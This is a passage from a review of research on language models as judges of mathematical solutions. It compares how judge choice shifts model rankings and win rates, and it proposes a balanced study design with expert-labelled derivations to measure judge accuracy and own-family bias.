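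The spread of 0.023 is small, but so is the advantage over guessing in some of the paper's mathematical tasks. With the main judge and the researchers' own criteria, AUC was 0.57 for predicting accepted answers on Math Stack Exchange, 0.60 for predicting votes there, and 0.77 for a task based on the Art of Problem Solving site. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the spread is between a twelfth and a third of the advantage, depending on the task. A model trained on the scores can also compensate for a consistently harsh judge. Because the labels are people's choices, the result doesn't show that judges from different families detect errors equally well.

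*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge affects a ranking of models. Three models each worked on 52 hard mathematical problems and could ask a judge with a reference solution whether intermediate claims were true. Depending on the judge, Gemini 3 Flash solved between 59.6% and 69.2% of the problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 between 34.6% and 48.1%, and Kimi K2 between 32.7% and 38.5%.

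Gemini ranked first with every judge, which is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on the judge's family. But its lowest score was 11.5 points above any other model's highest score, so it was fairly easy for the judges to agree on first place. DeepSeek's score varied by seven problems out of 52 depending on the judge, and its range overlaps with Kimi's. Judges with a reference solution also have an easier task than those that must find errors without one.

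Another part of the same study shows why a stable order can be misleading. Models recreated web pages with help from a judge, which also scored the result. Changing the judge model, which also changed the initial description of the page, left the four models in the same order. But GPT-5 mini's lead over Grok 4.1 Fast grew from 0.8 points under Qwen-VL-Max to 10.9 under Gemini 2.5 Flash. If another model had scored slightly below GPT-5 mini, the choice of judge could have determined which of the two ranked higher.

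Krishnan and colleagues also report results from more than one judge. They compared responses from a model following a prompt built from 20 preference examples with responses from a model fine-tuned on many more examples. The table shows how often each judge preferred the prompted model under the same settings.

| Subject | Gemma as judge | GLM-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77% | 72% |
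| Code | 67% | 70% |
| Technical questions | 64% | 83% |
| Common misconceptions | 93% | 68% |
| General helpfulness | 29% | 58% |

On mathematics, the judges differ by only 5 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 comparisons. On general helpfulness, they choose different winners. Perhaps correctness gives judges from different families a common standard that open-ended questions lack. Gemma helped write the prompt but didn't consistently favour the result.

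The agreement on mathematics doesn't show that either win rate is accurate. If GLM-5.1 were right on exactly 70% of pairs and its errors favoured neither side, the win rate from its verdicts couldn't exceed 70%, even for a model that won every time. That win rate was 72%, so its accuracy on these pairs may be higher than the 20-pair test suggests, or its errors may favour the prompted model.

### A design that separates the causes

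A suitable test could use three model sizes from each of four families, all released at about the same time. Running each of these 12 judges with and without long reasoning gives 24 versions.

The same four families would write the solutions. Each pair would contain one correct derivation and one flawed one, and the test would cover all 16 (4 × 4) combinations of families, including those in which both solutions come from the same family. With 60 pairs per combination, the test would have 960 pairs, which could come from 240 problems with four pairs each. The researchers would choose problems that every family sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so that no family had to judge only problems it finds unusually hard.

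At least two experts would mark every derivation without knowing who wrote it, and locate the first serious error. A third expert would settle disagreements. Half of the pairs in each combination would have errors that both experts found quickly, and half would have errors that one of them missed. Each judge would see every pair twice in each order. Requiring judges to identify the error as well as choose a solution would expose those that choose correctly for the wrong reason.

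The judging is feasible, since it takes 960 × 4 × 24 = 92,160 verdicts, about a sixth of the number in Norman's audit. Expert marking takes more effort, because two marks for each of 1,920 derivations, at 15 minutes per mark, add up to 960 hours. Adding an older release of each judge would double the number of verdicts but require no new marking.

One can then compare sizes within a family, and families at similar sizes. To measure own-family preference, one would have judges from different families compare the same solutions, as Awuni and colleagues did, but measure each judge's accuracy. Suppose a Qwen judge is right on 87% of pairs in which only the correct solution is Qwen's and 73% of pairs in which only the flawed solution is Qwen's, a gap of 14 points. If judges from other families score 84% and 76% on the same pairs, 8 of those points can be attributed to the solutions and the remaining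 6 to the Qwen judge's preference for its own family.

This design would usually detect a 5-point difference between two judges if they were right on mostly the same pairs. It would estimate own-family preference less precisely, because each family has only 180 pairs of each kind. The difference in accuracy for one judge would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, and more after subtracting the difference for other judges. A study focused on own-family preference would need several times as many pairs or would have to average over the four families.

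None of the studies described so far tests judges on expert-labeled derivations across all combinations of model size, model family, solution source, presentation order and difficulty.

| Study | Judges | Source of solutions | Both orders | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Calculation to Adjudication* | Three families, two or three sizes each | The same eight models | Yes | Final answers |
| Awuni and colleagues | Four families, small and large | The same four families | Yes | No known right verdict |
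| Ulusan and colleagues | Several families, some with two sizes | Mostly Claude Opus 4.5 for the flawed proofs | Yes | Lean type checker |
| Naik and colleagues | Several families, two with two sizes | Several language models | No, single proofs | Experts |

Researchers could save work by using existing collections of proofs. For example, they could pair correct and flawed proofs of the same problem from the Open Proof Corpus. They would have to exclude judges trained on the corpus. They would also have to balance the pairs by which model wrote each proof, so that a judge couldn't score well just by recognising a model's style.
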